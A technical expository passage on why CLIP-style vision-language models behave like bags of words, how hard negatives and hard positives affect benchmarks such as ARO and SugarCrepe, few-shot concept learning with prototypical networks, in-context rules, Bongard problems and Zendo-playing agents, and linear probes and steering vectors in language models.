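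CLIP trains on batches of N image-caption pairs. *Fine-Grained Classification* (2025) describes the task as raising the similarity of these N real pairs and lowering that of the other N² − N possible pairings in the batch. The loss is the contrastive loss of the previous section, applied in both directions, so the model has to pick out the caption for each image and the image for each caption from the batch.

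### Why random captions rarely test word order

Suppose one image in the batch shows a horse eating grass, and the other captions describe a pizza, a bus, a wedding and so on. A model that only checks for the words "horse" and "grass" will find the right caption. Word order would matter if the batch also contained "the grass is eating the horse", but random batches almost never contain such a caption.

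The loss therefore provides almost no training signal for word order. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to each of 999 others, and the temperature is 0.01. The loss is then about 0.000002. If one of the others were a swapped caption, also with a similarity of 0.30, the loss would be 0.69.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues tested this in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). They shuffled the words of every caption in COCO and Flickr30k, two standard collections of captioned photographs, and measured how well several models still matched captions with images. Most models lost little accuracy, and the same happened when the researchers cut the images into pieces and shuffled those. A "bag of words", which lists a text's words without their order, is nearly enough for both the training task and the usual test of it.

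Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, proved that in an idealised version of CLIP, a text encoder can match images with their true captions perfectly and still give some false captions the same embedding as a true one. They model a caption as a sequence of words generated from the content it shares with the image.

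For example, "a white cat and a black dog play" means the same as "a black dog and a white cat play", so the two should have the same embedding. According to the theorem, an encoder may also give that embedding to captions that mix the two, position by position. Taking the colours from the first caption and the animals from the second gives "a white dog and a black cat play", which is false of the original scene. Chen and colleagues prove similar results for replacing a word and for adding one.

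Like the earlier theorem on feature suppression, this one shows only that such encoders exist, not that training will produce one. A bias towards easily learned features would favour the bag of words, but the proof doesn't include such a bias.

### ARO and NegCLIP

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 test cases. In its two main parts, a model is given an image and must choose between a true caption and an altered one, so guessing scores 50%. One part swaps the two objects in a relation ("the dog is behind the tree" becomes "the tree is behind the dog"), and the other swaps attributes ("the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door").

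In 2022, CLIP scored 62% on attributes, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. BLIP, another model of the time, scored 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs. It gave the caption "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81% for a picture of a horse eating grass.

To fix this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP (trained the finished model further) on batches with near misses added. These were versions of each caption with the words rearranged, and images that closely resembled those already in the batch. The resulting model is called NegCLIP. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues later measured scores of 70.9% for NegCLIP and 60.5% for CLIP on ARO's attribute items in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024).

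### Choosing the right caption without the image

Anyone can reject a false caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" without looking at the picture. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found this problem throughout the existing benchmarks. Programs had made the false captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, and many were absurd ("olives and grapes inside a plate") or ungrammatical.

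The researchers ran two models on the captions alone. One scored how plausible each caption was, and the other scored how grammatical it was. They took the higher-scoring caption as each model's answer. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, text-only scoring beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

Their replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 items, which they made in three stages:

1. ChatGPT wrote the false captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and fluent.
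2. People removed any that were in fact true of the image.
3. The researchers balanced what was left. If the plausibility and grammar scores favoured the true caption by certain amounts in 300 items, and favoured the false caption by the same amounts in 100, they kept 100 of each.

After the third stage, choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption gives the right answer only half the time. In one SugarCrepe pair, the true caption describes a man swinging a tennis racket while a group of people watches, and the false caption describes the group swinging while the man watches. The balancing removes only clues that the plausibility and grammar models can detect, so other patterns may remain.

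Hsieh and colleagues concluded that earlier work had hugely overestimated the gains from training on hard negatives, but some gains remained. In *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025) report that NegCLIP scored 76.5% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, compared with 62.7% for CLIP. Some of that difference may come from NegCLIP's familiarity with COCO, which was used to fine-tune it and also supplied SugarCrepe's images.

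### Edits that leave the caption true

In all of these tests, the edited caption is the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues added hard positives, which here are edited captions that still match the image. Their test set has 112,382 edited captions, half of them hard negatives and half hard positives, in two parts:

- In the "replace" part, a word or phrase changes. "Cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board far from pan" (false) and "cutting board near pan" (true).
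- In the "swap" part, which uses ARO's attribute items, phrases trade places. The true edit of "the crouched cat and the open door" is "the open door and the crouched cat".

The old measure counts an item as correct if the original caption scores higher than the false one. The new measure also requires the true edit to score higher than the false one.

| | Replace, old measure | Replace, new measure | Swap, old measure | Swap, new measure |
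|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 72.0% | 61.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives | 73.9% | 55.7% | 74.3% | 60.5% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 73.2% | 61.1% |
| Random ranking | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

CLIP fell by 14.9 points on replacements and 10.9 on swaps, an average of 12.9. The largest fall was 38.7 points, for DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives and on extra captions from a language model. People got about 99% right overall on a sample of 200 items, where an item counted as right only if two annotators both ranked it correctly. Faulty labels explain the few errors.

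The new measure is harder, and a random ranking scores 16.7 points lower on it, so some of CLIP's fall is to be expected. DAC-LLM falls by far more than 16.7 points, and its lead over CLIP on replacements shrinks from 26 points to two under the new measure.

Some of the hard positives also read oddly. More than a third of the edits to relations change "in" to "within", which produces captions such as "white horse within field". A model might score these lower because of their wording, much as the text-only models did with the older benchmarks. Odd wording can't fully explain the drop in scores, because scores also fell on swaps, where the true edits read naturally. But it may help explain why scores fell most on replacements.

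### An edited caption as a wrong caption

During fine-tuning on hard negatives, every edited caption is false, so signs of editing are a spurious feature that correlates perfectly with the label. The rule "give a high score to captions that roughly match the image and look unedited" fits the training data as well as the intended rule. Kamath and colleagues call this perturbation detection.

The average scores on replacements suggest that DAC-LLM learned something close to lowering the score of any edited caption, whether the edit was true or false. It gave original captions 0.160, false edits 0.134 and true edits 0.131, so true edits scored slightly lower than false ones. CLIP's averages, in the same order, were 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229. For one photograph of brown grass, a model fine-tuned on hard negatives scored "blue grass" above "chestnut grass".

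Kamath and colleagues also argue that the sensitivity carries over from one kind of edit to another, but the evidence is mixed. They count how often a model ranks one true caption above the false one and the other true caption below it. Models trained on replacements made this error on 23.2% of swap items on average, compared with 21.7% for CLIP. Models trained on swaps made it on 20.7% of replacement items, compared with 23.2% for CLIP.

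Peleg and colleagues report a similar reversal on SugarCrepe++, a later version of SugarCrepe that adds a second true caption in different words. On replacements, DAC-LLM scored higher than CLIP on the original SugarCrepe (89.4% vs. 80.0%) but lower on SugarCrepe++ (53.7% vs. 69.5%).

Chen and colleagues found that training on hard negatives made the embeddings of true captions and false edits much easier to tell apart. They take this as a sign that the encoder had previously been insensitive to the edits. But training that taught the encoder only to detect editing would have had the same effect, and their comparison didn't include edited captions that were still true.

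### Training on both kinds

Hard positives are edited captions that are still true, so they break the correlation between editing and falsehood. Kamath and colleagues generated one hard negative and one hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions, which made 1,775,259 captions with the originals. They then fine-tuned CLIP on all three kinds.

The resulting model scored 58.0% on replacements and 61.1% on swaps by the new measure. The same procedure without hard positives gave 55.7% and 60.5%, so the hard positives added 2.3 and 0.6 points. Most of the improvement over CLIP came from the hard negatives. The model's accuracy on replacements by the old measure dropped from 73.9% to 69.0%, probably because it could rely less on signs of editing.

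With hard positives alone, accuracy by the new measure was 49.8% on replacements and 51.2% on swaps. The model had apparently made the opposite mistake, learning that edits never change the meaning. Winston's arch program also needed both near misses and varied positives.

The kind of positive example also matters. One version of SVLC, an earlier method, added paraphrases of each whole caption to its hard negatives. On the new measure, this version scored about the same as plain SVLC on replacements (45.0% versus 44.5%) but much worse on swaps (45.4% versus 61.6%). A loose paraphrase differs from the original in many ways at once, so a model can learn little from it about any particular edit. Even minimal edits helped mainly with edits of the same type. A model trained on hard negatives and hard positives that were all swaps scored 51.6% on replacements, compared with 58.0% for the model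 trained on both swaps and replacements.

### Combining images

Fine-tuning on hard negatives often weakens CLIP at its original tasks, as *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) notes. DAC-LLM, for instance, classifies 51.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly without labelled examples, compared with 63.3% for CLIP. Some methods also need a language model to write captions or an image model to generate pictures.

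Peleg and colleagues avoid most of this cost with a method called CLIC, which joins two random images side by side. Suppose the captions are "A dog sleeps on a sofa" and "A bus waits at a stop". The joined image then gets:

- true captions, including the two sentences in either order and other sentences from the longer descriptions of the same images;
- one false caption, made by swapping a word between the sentences, such as "A bus sleeps on a sofa. A dog waits at a stop."

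The loss falls when the model scores each true caption above the false one and when it gives the two orderings the same embedding. Every second training step uses ordinary single images to keep the model from drifting too far from CLIP. Training changes only the text encoder. About a million examples are enough, which is roughly 0.01% of the number originally used to train CLIPS, a more recent relative of CLIP.

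One version of CLIC raised CLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe++ from 69.5% to 76.0% on replacements and from 45.7% to 61.5% on swaps, while ImageNet accuracy fell by one point. With CLIC, CLIPS reached 84.9% on replacements and 75.1% on swaps. Training with joined images and the false caption, but without the extra true captions, improved scores on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++, which is consistent with Kamath and colleagues' account.

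CLIC did not completely fix the text encoder. SugarCrepe++ also compares the captions with each other, without the image. On swaps, the CLIP version above got 23.1% right in that comparison, slightly less than CLIP's 25.9%.

### Newer models

A model could fail on a long caption because it can't combine the parts or because it doesn't recognise them. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, tried to separate these causes. For example, the caption "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room ..." has five elements: three objects, one attribute and one relation. In the joint test, the model has to score the full caption higher than five false versions, each with one element changed. In the separate test, it compares each of five short captions, such as "There is a sofa in the image", with a false version, and has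 to get all five right.

Seven models took both tests, including Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a recent embedding model from a family of multimodal language models. On captions with four elements covering objects, attributes and relations, it got 25.1% right in the joint test and 36.0% in the separate one. With twelve elements, it got 8.6% right in both. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that combining the parts accounts for only some of the failure.

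The comparison probably understates that effect, because guessing works better in the joint test. With four elements, guessing would score 20% in the joint test and 6% in the separate test; with twelve, it would score 7.7% and 0.02%. The Qwen model therefore did barely better than guessing on full captions, but far better on the parts.

CE-CLIP, which was trained on hard negatives, scored highest on full four-element captions, at 41.0%. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that such training can improve joint reasoning. But their test has no hard positives, so a model that detects edits could also do well on it.

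They did check whether the false captions could be identified from their wording alone. They used GPT-2, an old language model, to measure how surprising each caption's wording was, and compared each true caption with the one of four false captions that scored closest to it. The difference was negligible when the false captions changed objects or attributes. It was larger when they changed relations, enough to tell a random true caption from a random false one about 63% of the time.

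This audit pools captions from different images, so the larger differences between items could hide a clue that appears as a small difference within every item. Counting how often the true caption was the least surprising of the five would have been a more direct check.

Newer embedding models therefore still fail on captions like these. Gandhi and colleagues didn't test multimodal models that write answers, such as chatbots that accept images. Those models may make different mistakes, because they can process an image and a caption together instead of reducing each to a single embedding before comparing them.

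## Learning a concept from a handful of examples

People often learn a new concept from a few examples. A machine can do the same only if it starts with a bias towards some rules over others, because too many rules fit so few examples.

Suppose a program measures many properties of six positive and six negative images, and looks for a property with a cut-off that separates the two groups. A property unrelated to the concept will sometimes do this by chance. If the images are ranked by such a property, the six positives can occupy 924 different sets of places, and in two of these they are all at the top or all at the bottom. One unrelated property in 462 therefore separates the images perfectly. A program that measures 5,000 unrelated properties, about the number of entries in a large embedding, will find around 11 that fit. With three images of each kind, one unrelated property in ten fits.

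If the program considers only 20 properties, including the right one, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of the other 19 produces a false match. Version spaces and the size principle also relied on a short list of candidate rules. For a modern learner, the restriction usually comes from training on other concepts or from having to express its rules in a particular language.

### Comparing a new item with class averages

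Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel described a simple way to reuse earlier training in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017). A prototypical network classifies a new item in three steps:

1. Compute the embedding of each labelled example.
2. Average the embeddings in each class. The average is the class's prototype.
3. Give the new item the label of the nearest prototype.

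If d₊ and d₋ are the new item's distances from the positive and negative prototypes, the probability of "positive" is

e^(−d₊²) / (e^(−d₊²) + e^(−d₋²)).

The network trains on many small tasks of the same form. For each task, the developer picks a few classes, uses a few items from each as the labelled examples, and tests the network on other items from those classes. The loss is the negative natural log of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Training changes the encoder so that averages of a few embeddings can be used to classify new items well. The network can then learn a new concept just by computing new averages.

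The prior preference enters through the scale the encoder gives each feature, as the toy embedding of redness, squareness and size shows. Let the positives be red squares with the average (1, 1, 0.5) and the negatives blue circles with the average (0, 0, 0.5). A blue square at (0, 1, 0.5) is equally far from both averages, so the network gives "positive" a probability of 50%. Doubling the scale of colour would lower this probability to 5%, while doubling the scale of shape instead would raise it to 95%. An encoder trained on classes that mostly differ in shape will probably give shape a larger scale, and so favour "square" over "red" before it receives any examples of the new concept.

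A prototypical network can also learn from a near miss. If the only positive is a red square and the only negative is a blue square of the same size, the two prototypes differ only in colour, so shape has no effect on the answer.

Averaging loses some information, however. Write c₊ and c₋ for the prototypes and x for the new embedding. The difference between the squared distances is

d₋² − d₊² = 2(c₊ − c₋)·x + |c₋|² − |c₊|²,

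which makes this a linear classifier with weights that come directly from the averages. If the positives are red squares and blue circles, and the negatives are red circles and blue squares, both prototypes are at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the network can only guess. An exemplar-based learner, which compares the new item with each example separately, would not have this problem.

### Made-up concepts in a prompt

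A language model can learn a concept from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) studies this using an invented word, "bnik". Each example gives a total number of objects, the number that a person has, and whether the person has "bnik" of them. Suppose Alice doesn't have bnik of the apples when she has 3 out of 10, but does when she has 10 out of 15. "Bnik" could then mean "more than half" or "more than five". If she now has 10 out of 20, she has bnik of the apples under the second meaning but not the first.

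Wang and colleagues measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula. The formulas could use comparisons, "and", "or" and multiplication by a fraction. "Less than 5" needs one operator, and "between 5 and 10" needs three (two comparisons and an "and"). They discarded any concept that gave nearly the same answers as a simpler one. Otherwise, a model that had learned "more than 5" would score almost perfectly on "more than 5 but not 7".

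The experiment covered 18 concepts at each of five levels of complexity. Each prompt contained ten positive and ten negative examples, and the models answered 1,000 prompts per concept. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the prompts, so guessing would score 50%. From the simplest level to the most complex, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and from 90% to 74% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was between −0.85 and −0.96 for the four models, but each correlation was calculated from only five averages, and for the largest model it narrowly missed statistical significance.

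Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a bias for simplicity similar to that of people, who also find concepts with longer formulas harder to learn. This is plausible, but a learner that copied the labels of the closest numbers in the prompt would probably show the same decline, because more complex concepts tend to divide the numbers into more pieces, so more of the new numbers fall near a boundary. The models only had to answer yes or no, so the results don't show whether they inferred a rule at all. The models also date from 2024, and every prompt used the same template.

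### A network trained to write rules

Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, trained a network to produce a rule. Each example is a list of yes-or-no properties with a label, and the output is a formula such as "(fever and cough) or (chills and body aches)". The network receives statistics about each property, such as how often it is true among the positives and among the negatives, instead of the property's name. It can therefore work on a new subject without further training.

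All the training data are artificial. For each task, a program draws 6 to 12 properties, a random rule with up to six clauses joined by "or", and 24 to 48 labelled examples. Training on these tasks gives the network a prior that favours fairly short rules.

The program also plants three spurious properties in each task. In one half of the examples, a planted property is true for 30% of the positives and 70% of the negatives. In the other half, the percentages are reversed. The program then shuffles the examples. The planted properties are meant to teach the network to reject properties that work in only some of the examples. But over the whole set, a planted property is true for half of the positives and half of the negatives, so a learner that selects properties by their overall correlation with the label would reject it too. Learning to reject such a property is easier than learning to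 ignore colour when most squares are red.

A separate test was closer to that problem. Phua added up to 32 irrelevant properties, each matching the label in up to 90% of the examples. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every setting, and was 97.6% with all 32 properties at 90%. Phua concludes that the network had learned to ignore these properties, but a network that relied on them could score just as well. If the properties mismatch the label independently of one another, a rule with eight clauses, each requiring three different irrelevant properties, would be right about 99% of the time. Measuring how often the network wrote the correct rule in this test would have been more informative.

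That measure does appear in another experiment, where it differs a lot from accuracy. The network's rule was logically equivalent to the true one 99.5% of the time for rules with a single property, but 24.0% of the time for rules with four clauses of three properties each. Prediction accuracy was between 85% and 100% throughout. The two measures differ because an incomplete rule can still predict well. A clause of three properties holds for one random input in eight, so if the four clauses share no properties, leaving one out changes the answer for only about 8% of inputs.

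On 14 public datasets, including ones about mushrooms, credit applications and votes, the network averaged 69.7%. The best method trained separately on each dataset averaged 82.7%. Twelve of the datasets had more properties than the network had met in training, which may explain part of the gap.

### Bongard problems

In his 1970 book *Pattern Recognition*, Mikhail Bongard published 100 visual puzzles to show what the pattern-recognition programs of the time could not do. Each Bongard problem consists of six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver must state the rule that separates them. The rule might be triangles against quadrilaterals, spirals that turn in opposite directions, or more solid shapes than outlined ones.

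With so few drawings, there is a real risk that a program will find a rule that separates the two sides only by accident. In problem 71, the drawings on the left contain three shapes nested one inside another, and those on the right don't. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, gave measurements such as area, position and perimeter to a standard program. It separated the two sides perfectly using small differences in perimeter that were unrelated to the intended rule.

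Depeweg and colleagues' own system has a much more restricted set of rules. It first identifies shapes and properties such as size, orientation and whether one shape is inside another. It then searches for a rule in a small formal language that can combine these properties, count shapes and compare groups. They also take into account that Bongard chose his drawings to communicate a concept. In problem 71, for instance, he varied the kinds and number of shapes to exclude narrower rules.

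Later researchers built larger collections in the same format. Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *RuleForge*, compare several of them with their own:

| Collection | Images | Problems | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard's originals (1970) | Drawings | 100 | State the rule |
| Bongard-LOGO (2020) | Drawings | 12,000 | Classify a new image |
| Bongard-HOI (2022) | Photographs of people using objects | about 53,000 | Classify a new image |
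| Bongard-OpenWorld (2024) | Images from the web | 1,010 | Classify a new image |
| Bongard-Forge100k (2026) | Computer-drawn scenes | 108,797 | Choose the rule from a list, and state it |

It is easier to score how a solver classifies a new image than to score a rule it writes, but the solver can classify the image correctly without working out the rule, by choosing whichever set of examples the image resembles more.

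### From 43 problems to 51

Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2025), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, tested multimodal models from 2024 on the original problems. OpenAI's o1 solved 43 of the 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 31, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 25 each. Twenty people attempted 99 of the same problems and solved about 47 on average; the best solved 68.

The models often failed to apply rules that they could state. Wüst and colleagues gave them two further tests. In one, the models received the correct rule for each problem and had to classify the twelve drawings. In the other, they only had to include the correct rule in a list of suggestions. By a slightly different count, o1 solved 44 problems, but it passed both further tests on only 14 of them.

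Part of this gap comes from all-or-nothing scoring, as with contrast sets, because a model had to classify all twelve drawings correctly. But some errors were systematic. On the spiral problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered "clockwise" for nearly every drawing. A model that solves such a problem must have found the rule without correctly identifying each spiral, perhaps by guessing a likely rule from the whole picture.

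A program makes the link between the rule and the drawings explicit. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, combined programs with reasoning in words:

1. A multimodal model proposes 12 candidate rules.
2. For each rule, it writes programs that classify the drawings, leaving certain numbers open. To separate elongated shapes from compact ones, for example, a program can measure how round each shape is, but it also needs a cut-off.
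3. An optimiser tries 15 values to find the ones that classify the most training drawings correctly.
4. If a program gets at least 90% of these drawings right, the system uses it to judge the rule. Otherwise, the model classifies the drawings by reasoning in words.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the system solved 51 of the 99 problems, four more than the average person. Claude solved 44 on its own. When given the correct rule for a spatial problem, Claude classified held-out drawings more accurately with programs (79.2%) than in words (74.4%). On problems about numbers, it was more accurate in words (87.8%) than with programs (75.6%).

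The lead over people is less certain than it looks. For each request, the model saw the correct rules for three other problems, including the ones just before the current problem in the book. Wüst and colleagues don't describe giving their participants similar help. Participants also had to give a rule for each side, while the system had to give only one. The five best participants averaged about 63.

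Claude may also have seen the answers in its training data. To check this, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the positive and negative drawings, and accuracy hardly changed (83.5% before and 83.8% after). But they did this in the test where the model already had the correct rule, so the result could not show whether the model had memorised the rules. Testing the model on new problems would be a better check.

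### Choosing a rule and stating it

The problems in Bongard-Forge100k are new, and Xu and colleagues tried to exclude rules that separate the positives from the negatives by accident. When the intended rule has two parts, they include near misses, which are negatives that satisfy one part but not the other, so that neither part is enough on its own. The generator also rejects a problem if a simple count, such as the number of objects, separates the two sides.

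In one task, the models chose the rule from a list, and in the other they stated it in their own words. The "familiar" rules in the table are ones that Xu and colleagues used to train some of the models. The "new combinations" join parts of familiar rules in ways that this training did not include. GPT-6-Sol did not receive this training.

| Model | Familiar, chosen | Familiar, stated | New combinations, chosen | New combinations, stated |
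|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 68.8% | 21.3% | 84.1% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 42.3% | 17.6% | 62.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after training | 87.3% | 38.3% | 58.7% | 1.7% |
| UniLIP-3B, before training | 64.1% | 4.8% | 37.6% | 0.2% |
| UniLIP-3B, after training | 85.0% | 24.6% | 66.0% | 16.5% |

When a model has a list of options, it relies much less on a prior preference for some rules over others, because it only needs to compare a few rules with the images. A list also helped o1 on the original problems. The model solved 43 without a list, 57 when it chose from 100 pairs of rules, and 91 when it chose from ten.

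GPT-6-Sol's main difficulty was probably finding the rule. When Xu and colleagues described the new combinations to it in words and asked it to write programs that drew matching and non-matching scenes, 83.4% of the scenes were correct.

The exact scores for stated rules are uncertain because a small language model judged the rules, and it agreed with people in 94% of 400 checked cases. Errors at that rate could easily double or halve a score of 5.3%, but they could not explain the gap between 5.3% and 84.1%.

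Training helped most with the rules the models had practised. Qwen3-VL became much better at choosing and stating familiar rules but slightly worse at choosing new combinations. Training may have given it a strong preference for particular rules instead of a better general method. UniLIP improved on the new combinations, so the decline isn't inevitable.

### Learners that choose their own examples

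In all of these tests, someone other than the learner chooses the examples. A learner that can ask for labels could choose more useful examples, for instance by taking a known positive and changing one attribute at a time. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tests this with a computer version of the board game Zendo, in which players try to work out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids.

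A game begins with one arrangement that follows the rule and one that does not. The player then builds a new arrangement and predicts its label. If the prediction is correct, the player may guess the rule. A wrong guess produces a counterexample, an arrangement that the guessed rule mislabels. The game ends when the player finds the rule or has seen 30 labelled arrangements.

The main agent was GPT-5-mini, which received instructions for the game and images of the arrangements. It won 44.5% of games across 22 rules. People played six of these rules and won 73.3% of their games, while the agent won 40% on the same six. One of the rules was "same number of blue pieces and red pieces". Seven of the ten people who tried it found the rule, but no agent working from images did.

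Another agent maintained a set of possible rules and updated their probabilities after each label. It predicted 75.2% of labels correctly, the most of any agent, but won only 13.6% of games. People predicted 53.9% correctly. Two things can explain why a player is good at predicting labels but bad at finding rules.

A wrong rule often gives the right labels. Suppose the hidden rule is "at least three red pieces and exactly one pyramid", and a player believes it is "at least three red pieces". The player will correctly label every arrangement that has fewer than three red pieces, and every arrangement that has at least three red pieces and exactly one pyramid. To find the mistake, the player has to build an arrangement with at least three red pieces and either no pyramids or more than one.

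The other is that informative tests are hard to predict. *Playing ZendoWorld* measures how informative a test is by its expected information gain,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the total probability of the rules that label the arrangement positive. If p is 0.5, the test yields one bit, which halves the options when they are equally likely. If p is 0.95, it yields 0.29 bits, and if all the remaining rules agree, it yields nothing. But when p is 0.5, even an ideal player predicts the label correctly only half the time. People's low label accuracy could therefore partly reflect good choices of test, although the researchers did not report the information gain of people's tests. The game also rewards easy predictions, since only a correct one allows a guess at the rule.

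To measure how informative the agents' tests were, the researchers gave the agents exact descriptions of the arrangements instead of images. They estimated each test's information gain from the 20 most probable rules that fitted the labels so far. If those rules were equally likely, narrowing them to one would take about 4.3 bits, or five perfect tests. After about ten examples, the tests chosen by GPT-5-mini and by the agent that tracked probabilities yielded almost no information. Randomly generated arrangements were more informative than either agent's choices. The only agent that did better than random had the full language of possible rules and chose arrangements for which the likely rules gave different labels.

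Poor vision doesn't fully explain the agents' failures, because GPT-5-mini won only 57.6% of games even with exact descriptions. When a counterexample ruled out a guess that was almost right, it often changed the guess too much and moved further from the hidden rule, and people did this too.

Larger models did not do clearly better than GPT-5-mini with the same instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 45.5% of games and Claude Opus 4.8 won 18.2%. These scores correspond to 10 and 4 wins out of 22, so each probably comes from a single run per rule, and a few lucky games would change them noticeably. Claude's label accuracy was only 29.1%, while guessing would give about 50%, so its answers may often have been unusable, for example because of their format.

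The human score is also imprecise. It comes from 60 games by 19 people, only five of whom played all six rules. The participants all came from the researchers' institution, and their instructions advised them to change one feature at a time.

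## Finding a concept inside a model with paired examples

A language model may contain information that does not appear in its answers. For example, its internal state might differ between true and false answers. To look for such differences, developers train a probe on the model's activations, the numbers that a layer computes while the model processes an input. The probe needs its own positive and negative examples. These are often contrast pairs, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", which are meant to differ only in whether the concept (here, truth) is present.

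### Computing a direction

Most probes are linear, so what they learn is a direction in the space of activations. Let z be the list of activations for one input. The difference-of-means method averages the activations of the positives and of the negatives, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

An input counts as positive if v·z is above the halfway point between v·μ⁺ and v·μ⁻. This is the same rule as choosing the nearer of two prototypes in a prototypical network.

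Logistic regression instead looks for the direction v and constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ(v·zᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)|v|²,

where N is the number of examples, yᵢ is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights.

A developer can use the direction v as a probe by giving each input the score v·z, where a high score suggests that the concept is present. The developer can also steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it runs, to push its behaviour towards the concept.

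Either use can go wrong if the positive and negative examples also differ in another feature, because that feature changes the direction. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones. The second is 2 for answers that follow the user's instructions and 0 for answers that don't. The training data contain ten true answers, nine of which follow the instructions, and ten false answers, one of which does. The average activations are (1, 1.8) for true answers and (0, 0.2) for false ones, so the difference of means is (1, 1.6), which is 58° away from the direction for truth, (1, 0).

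| Training data | Method | Direction | Score of a true, disobedient answer | Score of a false, obedient answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exception in ten | Difference of means | (1, 1.6) | 1 | 3.2 |
| One exception in ten | Logistic regression, no penalty, trained for long enough | close to (1, 0) | 1 | close to 0 |
| No exceptions | Either method | (1, 2), or a multiple of it | 1 | 4 |

Logistic regression can use the exceptions because it keeps adjusting the direction until it separates all the examples as widely as possible. An average gives each exception only a tenth of the weight. When there are no exceptions, truth and obedience are perfectly correlated, and both methods rank a false, obedient answer above a true, disobedient one. Pairing the examples doesn't prevent this, because subtraction cancels only what the two inputs in a pair share, and they don't share obedience if only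 the true answer in each pair obeys.

### Accurate probes for the wrong feature

Researchers who study image models call such a direction a concept activation vector. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether an accurate vector represents its concept. They trained a probe on ResNet-50's activations for each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. This is little evidence that the vectors represent the concepts, because there were far more activations than images.

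They then trained probes without any examples of the concept. For "horse", they ran the ordinary probe on images without horses until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. They then trained a second probe to distinguish those 50 images from other images without horses. Averaged over all the concepts, these second probes detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The vectors from the two probes for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.62, while the vectors for two related concepts, "sink" and "toilet", had a cosine of 0.44.

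Some of this similarity is built in, because the first probe selected the second one's positives. A few of those images may also share core features with the concept, just as cows and horses both have legs and fur. A more direct check is to replace the background of the test images. With random backgrounds, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for logistic regression and from 80.4% to 53.5% for difference of means, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Objects on random backgrounds look odd, which may explain part of the drop. Another kind of probe, trained to mark where in the image the object is, fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. It was the worst of the three on ordinary images and the best on altered ones, so a developer who compared accuracy only on ordinary images would have rejected it.

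More training data improved logistic regression but not difference of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues say this is because a few counterexamples hardly move an average, as in the toy example.

### Steering a language model

Steering vectors for language models usually come from difference of means. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed them for 36 sets of questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. Every question x has an answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour and an answer y⁻ that does not. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the two answers:

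s = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)].

They added the vector s to the activations of Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, and measured how much its preference for y⁺ over y⁻ changed on new questions. On average, the vector moved the model towards y⁺, but on about a third of the questions it moved the model towards y⁻. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

The vectors also depended on the wording of the training prompts. The researchers used seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. Vectors computed from the same questions under different types of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Random variation can't explain this, since vectors from different samples of 200 or more questions had similarities above 0.99 when the type of prompt stayed the same. No type of prompt gave clearly better steering.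 One possible explanation is that each vector combines part of the intended behaviour with features of its own prompt.

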